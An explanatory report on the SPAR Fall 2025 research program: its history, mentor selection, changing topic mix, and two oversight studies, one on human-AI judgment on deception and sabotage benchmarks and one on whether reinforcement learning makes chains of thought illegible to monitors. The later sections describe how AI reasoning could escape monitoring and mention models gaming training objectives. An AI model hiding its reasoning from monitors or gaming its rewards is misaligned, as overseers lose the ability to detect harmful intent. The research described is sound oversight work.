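# The SPAR Fall 2025 mentor project list

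## How a mentor's proposal became a research team

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote program for research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in the field, called mentors, propose projects that a team could finish in about three months. People newer to the field apply to the projects they like, and mentors choose their mentees from the applicants. SPAR calls each cycle a round. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend, though the program has since expanded to include policy and computer security.

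The Fall 2025 round ran from 15 September to 20 December 2025. SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects for it, nearly double the number in the previous round. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees in 55 countries.

### From student clubs to Kairos

SPAR began in early 2023, when a student club, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, asked AI safety researchers around the San Francisco Bay Area whether they had projects for students to work on. One organizer expected three to five proposals, but twelve researchers sent proposals. According to SPAR's retrospective on that first round (2023), 96 people applied and mentors accepted 38. Mentors saw the Berkeley applicants first and accepted half of them, compared with a third of the other applicants. The organizers took the program's name from a similar program at Stanford.

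The organizers already let each mentor decide how many students to take, whether to interview them and how selective to be, instead of assigning students to projects themselves. This is the rule that matters most for the later lists. The organizers chose it partly because senior researchers might be more willing to offer a project if they could set a high bar for joining it. The rule also left the organizers with little to do in the middle of the semester, but they admitted that it made it hard to tell which projects were going off track.

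For the Fall 2023 round, the Berkeley group joined with groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford and opened the program to students around the world. Sett announced a first wave of 18 projects, most of them in alignment. By May 2024 a small team outside the universities had taken over, and Lauren M (2024), in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!*, invited people who were not students. That October, in *Introducing Kairos*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) presented their new organization as SPAR's permanent home. Kairos has run the program since the Spring 2025 round (SPAR, 2024).

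### The proposal

Mentors proposed Fall 2025 projects through a form due on 20 July. In its call for mentors, SPAR (2025) invited graduate students, academics, employed or independent AI safety researchers, and people who had previously done relevant research full-time, such as former fellows at GovAI (an AI governance research center) or MATS (a training program for alignment researchers). Mentors did not need supervising experience. Proposals could cover technical AI safety (making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do) or AI security (protecting models and the hardware they run on). SPAR also wanted proposals on policy and governance, AI strategy (such as forecasting), and the effects of very powerful AI on society.

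Mentors supervised for 2 to 15 hours a week. In return, they got a team, and SPAR offered to fund computing costs. The Fall 2025 call did not state a limit on this funding. SPAR's offer of grants of up to $30,000 per project for research expenses came later, in the Spring 2026 round. Mentors could not expect a salary from SPAR, which *Mentor*, a listing with a July 2025 deadline, described as volunteer work.

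Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, so a mentor with four of them still gets 20 to 80 hours of research a week while spending perhaps a tenth or a fifth of that time on supervision. How much a beginner's work is worth depends on the project and on how well the mentor chooses mentees.

SPAR's staff also had to approve each proposal. The clearest account of their criteria comes from the Spring 2025 round, when SPAR told mentors that the most important one was whether a project addressed catastrophic risks from AI. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and technical staff at AI companies could propose anything within that scope. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to stay close to their existing research, and undergraduates could lead a project only in exceptional cases. SPAR repeated these seniority rules almost word for word for Spring 2026, and told mentees in that round that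 it had not changed its bar for mentors since Fall 2025. The same rules therefore probably applied in Fall 2025. Staff must have reviewed proposals quickly, because mentee applications opened on 27 July, a week after the mentors' deadline.

### Choosing the team

Mentees had until 20 August to apply. SPAR welcomed undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals with a background in a technical subject, such as machine learning, mathematics or security, or a more policy-related one, such as law or economics. It did not require research experience and said that many successful mentees had had none, but individual projects could have much stricter requirements. Most mentors read applications as they came in, so applying early helped. A few "off-cycle" projects started before the official date and filled up sooner than the rest.

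The mentor then decided whom to accept. In the Spring 2025 round, SPAR sent each mentor a live table of that project's applicants early in the window, and the mentor could begin interviewing and accepting people straight away. Staff would help with screening if a mentor asked. Under the Fall 2025 call, as under earlier ones, a proposal didn't commit mentors to anything until they accepted someone, so a mentor who disliked the whole pool could take no one and drop the project.

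According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, Fall 2025 projects drew between five and 249 applications each. SPAR attributes much of this range to famous mentors and prestigious employers. With 309 mentees on about 80 projects, the average team had just under four members. If the most popular project took a team of that size, it accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants. The mentor with five applications could have accepted nearly all of the applicants, though the same rules also allowed accepting none.

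SPAR also published acceptance rates by the number of projects a person applied to. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got onto one. The rate was 20% for three to five applications and 33% for six to ten. These are the chances of joining any project, and SPAR cites them when it urges people to apply widely.

To estimate how much each application contributed, suppose that every application had the same chance *p* of success and that the results were independent. Somebody who sends *n* applications then fails at all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so they get at least one acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that expression equal to the reported rate gives *p*. SPAR reported brackets rather than exact counts, so *n* must be guessed, and the middle of each bracket is the obvious guess.

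| Applications sent | Joined a project | *p* at the middle of the bracket | *p* at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 9% (*n* = 1.5) | 13% to 7% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5% (*n* = 4) | 7% to 4% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 5% (*n* = 8) | 6% to 4% |

If these guesses are right, an application from someone who sent only one or two was almost twice as likely to succeed as one from someone who sent more. If the 9% success rate had applied to everyone's applications, 31% of people who sent four would have got onto a project, as would 52% of those who sent eight.

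People who apply widely may write worse applications, but the drop could have other causes. Those who send a single application may be unusually well matched to one project, and would have done well there however many others they applied to. Early decisions could produce the same pattern, because a person whom a mentor accepts in the first week has little reason to send a third application and so counts as a success in the lowest bracket. The results of one person's applications are also unlikely to be statistically independent. SPAR says that mentors evaluate each application independently, but they all look at the same person's record, and a thin record will tend to fail everywhere. The drop might even come from the brackets themselves, since a constant *p* of just under 7% roughly fits all three rates if the typical applicants in the three brackets sent two, three and six applications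 respectively.

The number of applications may not explain all of the rise from 13% to 33%. People who apply to eight projects may be more determined than people who apply to two, or may have skills that more mentors want, in which case some of their extra success would have come anyway. Sending more applications can hardly hurt a person's chances, unless the quality of each one suffers, but an applicant who sends eight instead of two may gain less than 20 percentage points.

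SPAR's advice did not give the total number of applicants, but the acceptance rates put rough limits on it. If overall acceptance was between 13% and 33%, the 309 mentees came from about 940 to 2,400 applicants (ignoring anyone who turned down a place or sent more than ten applications). Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications in a later round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. It also thought that many more of the applications were now weak.

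### Three months of work, then Demo Day

SPAR had expected to accept a little over 200 mentees for Fall 2025 but accepted about 50% more. The Spring 2025 round had involved more than 160 researchers, by SPAR's count (2025). Mentors could choose the size of their teams, and their choices varied widely. On the Spring 2025 project list that SPAR (2025) published for its closing event, several mentors had a single mentee, while two mentors working on collective intelligence had 24 between them and another pair, who studied the economic risks of advanced AI, had 17. SPAR advised mentors to meet their teams every week, and a mentee in a team of one presumably got much more out of that hour than a member of a large team.

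SPAR checked progress mainly through compulsory midterm and final reports. It had few people to do more. Kairos had a staff of three in January 2026, a month after the round ended, and SPAR was only one of its programs. During the round, Kairos advertised for a part-time contractor to run workshops for mentees, talk to participants one-on-one and find judges for the closing event. Such a small office can run such a large program in large part because it leaves selection and supervision to mentors. Relying on mentors this way also brings the weakness that the Berkeley students noticed in 2023.

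The closing event, Demo Day, took place online on Saturday 13 December, a week before the official end of the round. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, invited the public to Gather Town, a website where visitors move figures around a virtual hall. Teams stood by their posters for an hour and a half, then there was an hour of short lightning talks. A career fair followed, with the first half hour for SPAR participants only. The organizations at the fair included METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The day ended with prizes, which at the Spring 2025 event had totaled $7,000, including $2,000 each for the best poster and the best talk.

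The invitation advertised more than 90 projects, but Kairos's own profile listed 80 for the round. Mentors splitting one project into several pieces of work could explain the difference, but that is a guess.

### What kind of list this produces

Each of the 80 projects reached the list because a researcher had an idea, wanted help with it, could spare at least a couple of hours a week and satisfied SPAR's staff. SPAR did not commission projects to fit a plan of what AI safety needed. The list therefore shows what a certain group of mentors wanted help with in the summer of 2025, and the number of projects on a topic does not show how much the field needs work on it.

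Several factors affect how many projects each topic has. Ideas that beginners can work on part-time for three months have an advantage over ideas that need years or access to a company's unreleased models. Mentors may also run as many projects as they can supervise, so one person can make a topic look popular. Stefan Heimersheim, for example, led three of the Spring 2025 projects, all on the inner workings of neural networks. A topic may also be missing only because the people who know it best were too busy to take on students that autumn.

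The organizers have some influence over the list. They reject proposals and recruit mentors, and for Fall 2025 they announced with some pride that they had substantially raised the share of projects on AI policy. But mentors could also propose subjects the call had not mentioned. The Fall 2025 list included projects on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, although the call had not mentioned it. SPAR (2025) added AI welfare to the subjects it wanted in the next call, for Spring 2026.

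Application numbers don't fix the ranking either, because they may not show which problems newcomers think matter. If SPAR is right that applicants follow well-known names, the 249 people who applied to the top entry in the table were choosing a mentor at least as much as a topic.

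## What subjects the list covered and how they changed between rounds

Every entry on a SPAR project list has a title, the mentors' names and affiliations, a short abstract and subject tags. The Fall 2025 figures below are based on SPAR's published totals, and the sample entries come from its list for the next round, Spring 2026.

In "Assessing the Global AI Hardware Supply", a Spring 2026 project by Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University, the team would study how well anyone can locate all the AI chips today and what it would take to do better. Countries would need this information to check whether others were keeping to an AI agreement. The project is tagged "International governance" and "Compute governance" (rules on the chips and data centers that AI needs). From the listing, which has a two-sentence abstract, applicants learn roughly what the question is and who would supervise the work,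 but very little about method.

The entries vary in scope. Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered data from four surveys of AI experts and invited mentees to look for patterns. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered to supervise any project the mentee chose, provided it was highly relevant to the work of MIRI's technical governance team. Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He listed forty candidate ideas in one entry. Each of these entries counts as one project in the totals below. The tags are also imprecise. For example, a project on restructuring language models so that people can interpret their parts is tagged "Economics of AI".

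### How many projects Fall 2025 had

SPAR advertised over 80 projects for Fall 2025, over 30 of them related to AI policy. The others covered technical safety, security and strategy. For Demo Day, SPAR highlighted mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), governance, evaluations of language models, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail).

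The exact number of Fall 2025 projects is uncertain. Kairos gave the total as 80, while SPAR wrote 90+ in the Demo Day invitation and went back to "80+" on the sign-up form. In the Spring 2026 announcement, SPAR described its 130+ projects as an increase of about 50% on Fall 2025. That suggests a Fall total of about 87, or 91 if the increase is calculated from the 137 projects eventually on the list. An increase from 80 to 130 would be 63%, which would be odd to round to 50%.

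SPAR offered 46 projects in Spring 2025 and said that Fall 2025 had nearly doubled that number, so the Fall list presumably had fewer than 92 when applications opened. A total in the high 80s would fit every figure except the "90+" and Kairos's 80. Kairos may have rounded down or counted only the projects that ended up with a team.

The "90+" is odd because one would expect the number of projects to fall between the call and Demo Day, not rise. In Spring 2025, SPAR offered 46 projects and listed 43 on the Demo Day page, but in a single post about that event it gave the number as both "45+" and "40+". SPAR's round numbers are probably accurate only to within five or ten projects. It matters little whether the Fall list had 80 or 90 entries.

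### The rise of policy

SPAR had almost no policy projects at the start. BASIS, a Berkeley student club, listed 11 of the roughly dozen projects from the Spring 2023 pilot in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley*, and none was about policy. Sett described the 18 projects in the first wave of Fall 2023 as mostly alignment research.

| Round | Projects | On policy | Policy share | Basis for the share |
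|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | About 12 | 0 of the 11 listed | 0% | Titles |
| Fall 2023, first wave | 18 | A minority | Unknown | Organizers' description |
| Spring 2025 | 46 offered, 43 at Demo Day | 4 of the 43 | 9% | Titles |
| Fall 2025 | 80 to 90 | Over 30 | Roughly 33–40% | Organizers' count |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | About 45 | 33% | Organizers' categories |

These shares are rough. The Spring 2025 share is the roughest because SPAR's Demo Day page lists titles and names but no abstracts or tags. The count of four includes only titles plainly about governments, funding, the economy or a country's AI industry. The four titles concern funding priorities for AI safety and governance, the economic risks of advanced AI, the state of Chinese AI development, and US government control of AI labs.

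Another five titles could arguably count as policy: "Alignment and Economics", "Information Safety", "Concrete Demos of AI Risks" and two projects on the security of AI chips, which could matter for enforcing rules about who uses the chips. Including all five would raise the share to 21%, still well below the Fall 2025 figure.

Policy made up a larger share of the Spring 2025 round by team places than by number of projects. The four policy projects had 29 of the 178 places, or 16% (some mentees were on two or three teams). Most of the 29 were on one 17-person team.

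The Spring 2026 figure has a different problem, which is that SPAR must have counted many projects in more than one category. It counted about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to), about 45 on policy and governance, about 21 on security, 18 on mechanistic interpretability, 11 on biosecurity, seven on the philosophy of AI and six on AI welfare. These add up to about 166, but the list had only 137 projects. Policy is therefore 33% of the projects but only 27% of the category entries.

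Of the 137 projects on the list, 47 (34%) have at least one tag for policy, governance or AI strategy. Eight of these have only the strategy tag, including one on the safety of AI agents that keep learning while they work, which most people would call technical. Without those eight, the share is 28%. Seven of the 47 are also biosecurity projects, a subject new to that round. If all biosecurity projects are excluded to make the figures comparable between rounds, 40 of the remaining 124 projects (32%) have at least one of the three tags.

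On any of these counts, policy's share of the list rose sharply between Spring and Fall 2025, then stayed level or fell slightly. If none of the three projects missing from the Spring 2025 Demo Day page was on policy, then policy went from four projects to over 30 within two rounds, while everything else went from about 42 to between 50 and 60. Policy would then have accounted for well over half of the growth. Even with the generous count of nine policy projects for Spring 2025, it accounted for about half or more. For Spring 2026, policy grew at about the same pace as the rest of the list.

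### What happened to the other subjects

Technical work did not shrink, but interpretability became a smaller share of the list. Eight of the 43 titles in Spring 2025 contain some form of the word "interpretability", and at least five more describe similar work, including Heimersheim's three, for a total of at least 13, or 30%. The Spring 2026 list has nearly twice as many, with 25 projects tagged as mechanistic or developmental interpretability (the study of how a model's workings form during training), but they make up only 18% of the list.

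AI welfare had no projects in Spring 2025, judging by the titles, and six in Spring 2026. Those six are only 4% of the list, but the subject is unusual for a program that started with alignment research alone. Biosecurity went straight from no projects to 11 in the Spring 2026 announcement and 13 on the list.

The program's remote format limited what those biosecurity projects could be. In *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, a page for Spring 2026 mentors, SPAR's organizers said they would not usually accept laboratory work. A biosecurity project did not have to be about AI if it might help against attacks that AI makes easier. So the list has projects on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on detecting engineered viruses in sequencing data, and one on incentives for cleaner indoor air.

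Three mentors proposed 14 of the 47 projects with policy or strategy tags in Spring 2026. Charles Martinet proposed six, and Aaron Scher and Anemone Franz, who works on biosecurity at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed four each. Without their projects, the policy count would drop to 33, and policy's share of the list would fall from 34% to 27%. If a few mentors also proposed a similar share of the 30-odd policy projects in Fall 2025, the jump in policy projects would have required fewer new mentors than the totals suggest.

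### Who the mentors were

The Spring 2023 mentors came from technical groups, so they were unlikely to propose much policy research. BASIS listed 11 projects that round, with mentors from an AI research center at Berkeley, the labs Redwood Research, FAR AI and Anthropic, and European universities. Several of the academics were also in the MATS training program.

By Spring 2025 the mentors' organizations included MIRI, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Convergence Analysis. In its call for Spring 2026 mentors, SPAR said earlier mentors had come from organizations like Redwood, METR, Google DeepMind and the think tank RAND, universities including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, and programs such as MATS and GovAI. The Spring 2026 list adds a good number of policy institutes, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

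SPAR's advertising tends to put the best-known names first, which can be misleading. The Spring 2026 announcement listed Google DeepMind first, but only two of the 137 entries have a mentor from Google DeepMind. Six have mentors from Anthropic's fellowship program, and none has a mentor who listed an OpenAI affiliation. Eight have mentors from MIRI or AI Impacts, which MIRI hosts. Fourteen have at least one "independent" mentor, who works outside any institution. Some other mentors, such as Gabriel Kulp of RAND, take part in a personal capacity, so an employer's name on the list does not mean that the employer backs the project.

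Some mentors returned in later rounds, including Kellin Pelrine and Walter Laurito, who supervised projects in both Spring 2023 and Spring 2025. Ten of the 41 mentors on the Spring 2025 Demo Day page were on the list again in Spring 2026, with 16 projects between them. Kulp kept working on how to extract information from a graphics chip by measuring side effects such as its power use. Elliott Thornley moved from training AI agents that let people shut them down to testing whether language models allow this. Scher, whose Spring 2025 team had reviewed Chinese AI development, offered projects on how countries could verify an AI agreement.

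Subjects can also carry over from one round to the next. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) came out of a Fall 2025 project. For Spring 2026, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind proposed studying a closely related question, how people and AI together could better spot harmful conversations.

At least five Spring 2025 mentees had become mentors by Spring 2026, judging by the names on the two lists. Xavier Poncini, who had been on one of Heimersheim's teams, offered an interpretability project at the research group Simplex. Ariana Azarbal, who had been on a team studying a training method called gradient routing, co-led a project on stopping models from gaming their training objectives. Juan Vazquez, who had helped test whether AI agents collude when they bargain, proposed to study whether agents behave more ethically if they deliberate together. Joël Christoph and Michał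 Kubiak, who had been on the 17-person economics team, both offered policy projects.

Five out of more than 160 is only about 3%, but less than a year separated the two lists, and SPAR usually wanted mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Three months of part-time work is unlikely to have taken anyone from beginner to that level. Some of the five had probably done research before they joined SPAR, so their return is weak evidence of how fast the program trains people. It is better evidence that people who have taken part in the program want to use it again.

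### Why the mix changed

A wider call for mentors does not explain the rise in policy projects. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) had already invited proposals on policy and governance, strategy and security for Spring 2025, and Lauren M had linked to a separate list of governance projects for Summer 2024. The only subject that SPAR added for Fall 2025 was the effect of very powerful AI on society. That addition may have brought in a few projects on jobs or the economy that were then counted as policy, but hardly two dozen.

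Biosecurity projects appeared in Spring 2026 because SPAR widened its call that round to accept them. The same call named AI welfare, which may have attracted some of the round's six projects on that subject.

SPAR kept the same admission bar while the list grew by half for Spring 2026, so more researchers wanted to become mentors, or at least more of them had proposals that SPAR would accept. But a larger pool does not by itself change the mix of subjects. If the Fall 2025 mentors had split between subjects as the Spring 2025 mentors did, a list of 85 projects would have had about eight on policy, or 18 on the generous count. Either the new mentors were unusually interested in policy, or someone sought out people who were.

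SPAR's staff were probably responsible for the larger policy share, since SPAR took credit for it when it announced the round. In 2023, Sett was already "especially excited" to see more governance and engineering work in the second wave, and Kairos describes its mission as bringing people into AI safety and policy. Fall 2025 was also the first round that Kairos had much time to prepare, since it announced itself in October 2024 and the deadline for Spring 2025 mentors was 25 November.

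*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026), a study of the project lists of SPAR and three other programs, describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". For most of SPAR's subjects, the only clear bets are those of individual mentors on their own ideas. Policy in Fall 2025 is the exception, if the organizers deliberately sought more policy projects.

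SPAR did not say in the announcement how it raised the share. Staff could have recruited at think tanks or accepted policy proposals more readily than technical ones. Alternatively, more policy researchers may have applied in the summer of 2025 without any effort by SPAR, and the organizers may have presented the increase as their own achievement. Recruitment seems the most likely explanation because so many policy institutes were on the list by the following round, but a surge of interest would have had the same result. The number of proposals on each subject, including those SPAR turned down, would do much to settle the question.

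## Two technical projects and what they found

Two of the technical projects that name SPAR Fall 2025 in their write-ups dealt with how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at much of the work. One team tested whether people and an AI make better judgments together than either does alone. The other studied whether a common way of training models makes their written reasoning harder to read.

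### Combining human and AI judgments

Complementarity is the amount by which a human and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Suppose an AI gets 70 out of 100 questions right and a person gets 50 right, including 10 of the 30 the AI gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would get 80 right, 10 more than the AI alone, so the maximum complementarity is 10 percentage points.

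In practice, nobody knows whether to trust the person or the AI on a given question. In this example, the AI also gets 30 questions right that the person gets wrong. Handing the person 20 questions at random would, on average, fix two of the AI's errors and add six new ones. The gain from any rule for handing over questions is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the number of those questions that only the person gets right and *b* is the number that only the AI gets right. The rule therefore has to select the AI's errors, particularly those a person would not make.

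This matters for supervision because neither AI nor human supervisors are good enough alone. An AI can check another AI's work cheaply, but it may have the same blind spots or be fooled by the same tricks. People are slow, and on many tasks they are now less accurate than AI. If the two make different mistakes, combining them well could catch harmful behavior that one of them would miss.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) tested this on a wide range of questions. The mentor was evidently Rishub Jain, the lead author, who "conceived, recruited for, and directed" the project. The team was large for SPAR, with 15 other authors, though not all of them were necessarily mentees. Different people built the datasets, recruited the raters, designed the interface and ran the statistics. According to the acknowledgments, the project would not have existed without SPAR,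 which provided funding and helped with recruitment.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues had already measured how accurately people and an AI judged factual claims, separately and in combination. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. The Fall 2025 team wanted to know whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

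### Four more right answers out of 952

The team took 1,886 questions from nine existing collections covering factual knowledge, long documents, difficult reasoning and the detection of deception by an AI. Three to five people answered each question, from a pool of more than 420 recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the team used its most common answer.

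The team dropped one collection, SimpleQA Verified, because the AI scored 98.3% on it, which left almost nothing for people to correct. The team then used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores, so that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. It used the same questions to choose the cutoffs for handing a question to people. The results come from the other 952 questions.

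The simplest rule used the AI's answer unless its confidence fell below a cutoff. A stricter rule switched to the human answer only if the AI's confidence was low and the humans' confidence was high. The table gives the results for the stricter rule, with the majority answer used as the human answer.

| Collection | What it tests | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Looking up facts | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
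| QuALITY | Reading long passages | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting deception | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting deception | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
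| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. On the three deception collections, which are the closest to real supervision, the combination did exactly as well as the AI alone.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. Switching from the AI's answer to people's on a random question was therefore roughly three times as likely to do harm as good, so it made sense for the rules to leave 93% to 99% of questions to the AI.

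To do better, the rules needed a sign that the AI was wrong, and its stated confidence was a poor one. On the deception collections, a correct answer was no more likely than a wrong one to come with the higher confidence. Unfortunately, two of those collections, Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena, were also where people and the AI differed most in the mistakes they made. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI noticed technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. The team suggests looking for signs of error in the model's internal activity instead, which seems sensible if its stated confidence is uninformative.

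The study was too small to distinguish a 0.4-point gain from no gain. The team had calculated that it needed 1,500 questions for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Jain's earlier study. It collected enough, but only 952 remained after it dropped SimpleQA and set aside the calibration questions. The effect was also smaller than in Jain's study. The team estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

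The wider gap between people and AI probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result. People trailed the AI by 19 points here, compared with seven there. The raters were also all laypeople, although the questions covered graduate-level science. Experts could have given the rules many more errors to correct. The team also notes that it tested only one model, and that some of these public questions may have been in its training data.

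### Helping people with the hardest questions

The team also tried to improve people's accuracy. For this it picked the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. Even on these, the AI got 37.7% right, compared with 35.2% for the majority answer of unaided people and 28.4% for the average individual.

In the first method, "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The team concludes that people relied on the AI too much.

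That may be right, but the two numbers are weak evidence for it. When the AI's own answer is right, the pair of suggestions will nearly always include the right answer. When it is wrong, the pair includes the right answer only if the other suggestion happens to be correct. So even people who weighed both suggestions carefully would gain more on questions the AI got right. If participants had trusted the AI blindly, they should also have done worse than before on the questions it got wrong, but on average they did slightly better. The team's reading of individual responses is better evidence. It found that participants latched onto the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

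The second method, "subtask delegation", had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones. People answered the roughly one-fifth on which the model had low confidence, and the model then assembled a final answer. The team reports that this method beat unaided people by 10 points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Each of these gains amounts to between two and four questions. The QuALITY gain probably has little to do with people, because they handled only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final accuracy, 62.5%, was the same as the AI's own. The FACTS Search result is more promising, because people handled nearly half of the subtasks and accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. But with only 20 questions, the result justifies little beyond running a larger test.

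Delegation produced wrong answers to all 17 deception questions, although unaided people had got nine of them right. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, but its detailed results show an accuracy of zero. The model had split up the subject of the conversation instead of the task. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody assessed whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. A better prompt might fix this. Over all 122 questions, delegation lowered the majority's accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%.

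Neither method improved on combining AI with unaided people. The best such combination got 41.8% of these questions right, against 41.0% with top-2 assistance and 39.7% with delegation.

The paper does report one strong statistical result: all three combinations had more than two and a half times the odds of answering these questions correctly that the AI had alone. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Odds that much higher would ordinarily raise the AI's accuracy from 37.7% to about 61%, but even perfect choices between the AI and individual people would have reached only 53%. The statistical model adjusts for how hard each question is, which can inflate odds ratios. But the effect also disappeared when the team used majority answers, so the raw counts seem a better guide.

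### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

When people can't reliably judge an AI's answers, reading its reasoning might help. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, proposes using an automated monitor to read these chains and flag signs of harmful intent. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its answers may still reveal them in its reasoning.

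In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that the chain of thought should contain useful information because the design of current models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because they struggle to leave information out even when told to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, describes reading the chains as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. It also reports that researchers worry this advantage could disappear with changes in training, or with more of the same training.

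The second Fall 2025 project took up that worry. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, by Julian H, RohanS and colleagues, appeared on 6 January 2026, less than three weeks after the round ended. It examines how reinforcement learning affects legibility, meaning how easily a human or another model can follow a chain of thought. The team said they did the work because monitoring could become a core part of AI safety, provided that more capable models don't become much harder to monitor. RohanS, presumably the project's mentor, is probably Rohan Subramani of Aether (2025), a small research group that had chosen to focus on monitorability.

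In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model receives a question *x*, writes a chain *z* and gives an answer *y*. A program checks the answer and returns a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then changes the model to raise its average reward. In the simplest version, every word of a chain that led to a correct answer becomes more likely, although the reward does not depend on *z*.

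So training doesn't penalize a private shorthand that works as well as English. It can even reinforce odd phrases that didn't help, if they happened to appear in successful chains of thought. But the model starts out from human text, and clear reasoning may be the best way for it to reach the answer. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Whether training makes the reasoning harder to read

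*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) seemed to find clear cases of the problem. Of 14 models, three trained with reinforcement learning (R1 and R1-Zero from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ from Alibaba) often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their chains, then gave coherent answers. The chains from Anthropic's Claude models were much easier to read. The nonsense also seemed to help models reach their answers, because accuracy fell by 53% when they had to answer from the legible parts alone.

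The result for R1 has not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting R1 for Jose's experiment had set it up badly, and reran the code with another host. The test gave R1 three attempts at each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions, without the answer options. Another model, GPT-4o, graded how hard each chain of thought was to read.

| | Jose's host | New host |
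|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct. The first column is nostalgebraist's recount of Jose's data.)

On the questions where Jose's chains had been least legible, 78% of the original host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% at the new host. If the nonsense had been an efficient private language, the original host should have done at least as well as the new one. Much of the nonsense most likely came from a faulty installation, not from training.

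Jose found this convincing, and accepted in a reply that the paper had made some claims without good evidence. Jose still thought that illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more, and that this would be worrying if people couldn't monitor the illegible reasoning. Jose also thought the results for QwQ might be less sensitive to the choice of host, but was not sure. And nostalgebraist doesn't think all illegibility is an artifact. In nostalgebraist's experience, OpenAI's o3 answers such questions with chains of thought that start out strange but readable and soon stop making sense.

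Like faulty hosting, earlier training can make comparisons of finished models misleading. Before reinforcement learning, nearly all developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) train them to imitate selected examples of reasoning, according to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*. A model might write clearly because of those examples, regardless of how reinforcement learning affected it. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which interested the SPAR team, one has to compare the same model before and after that step, using the same setup to run it.

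*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, follows models through this kind of training, and its results are more encouraging than Jose's. It confirms earlier reports that monitorability can improve by itself early in training on outcomes, but finds that this happens only with some training data. Varied data and instruction-following data help, while very hard training problems add little. Chains are also less monitorable on harder test problems, where overseers most need help.

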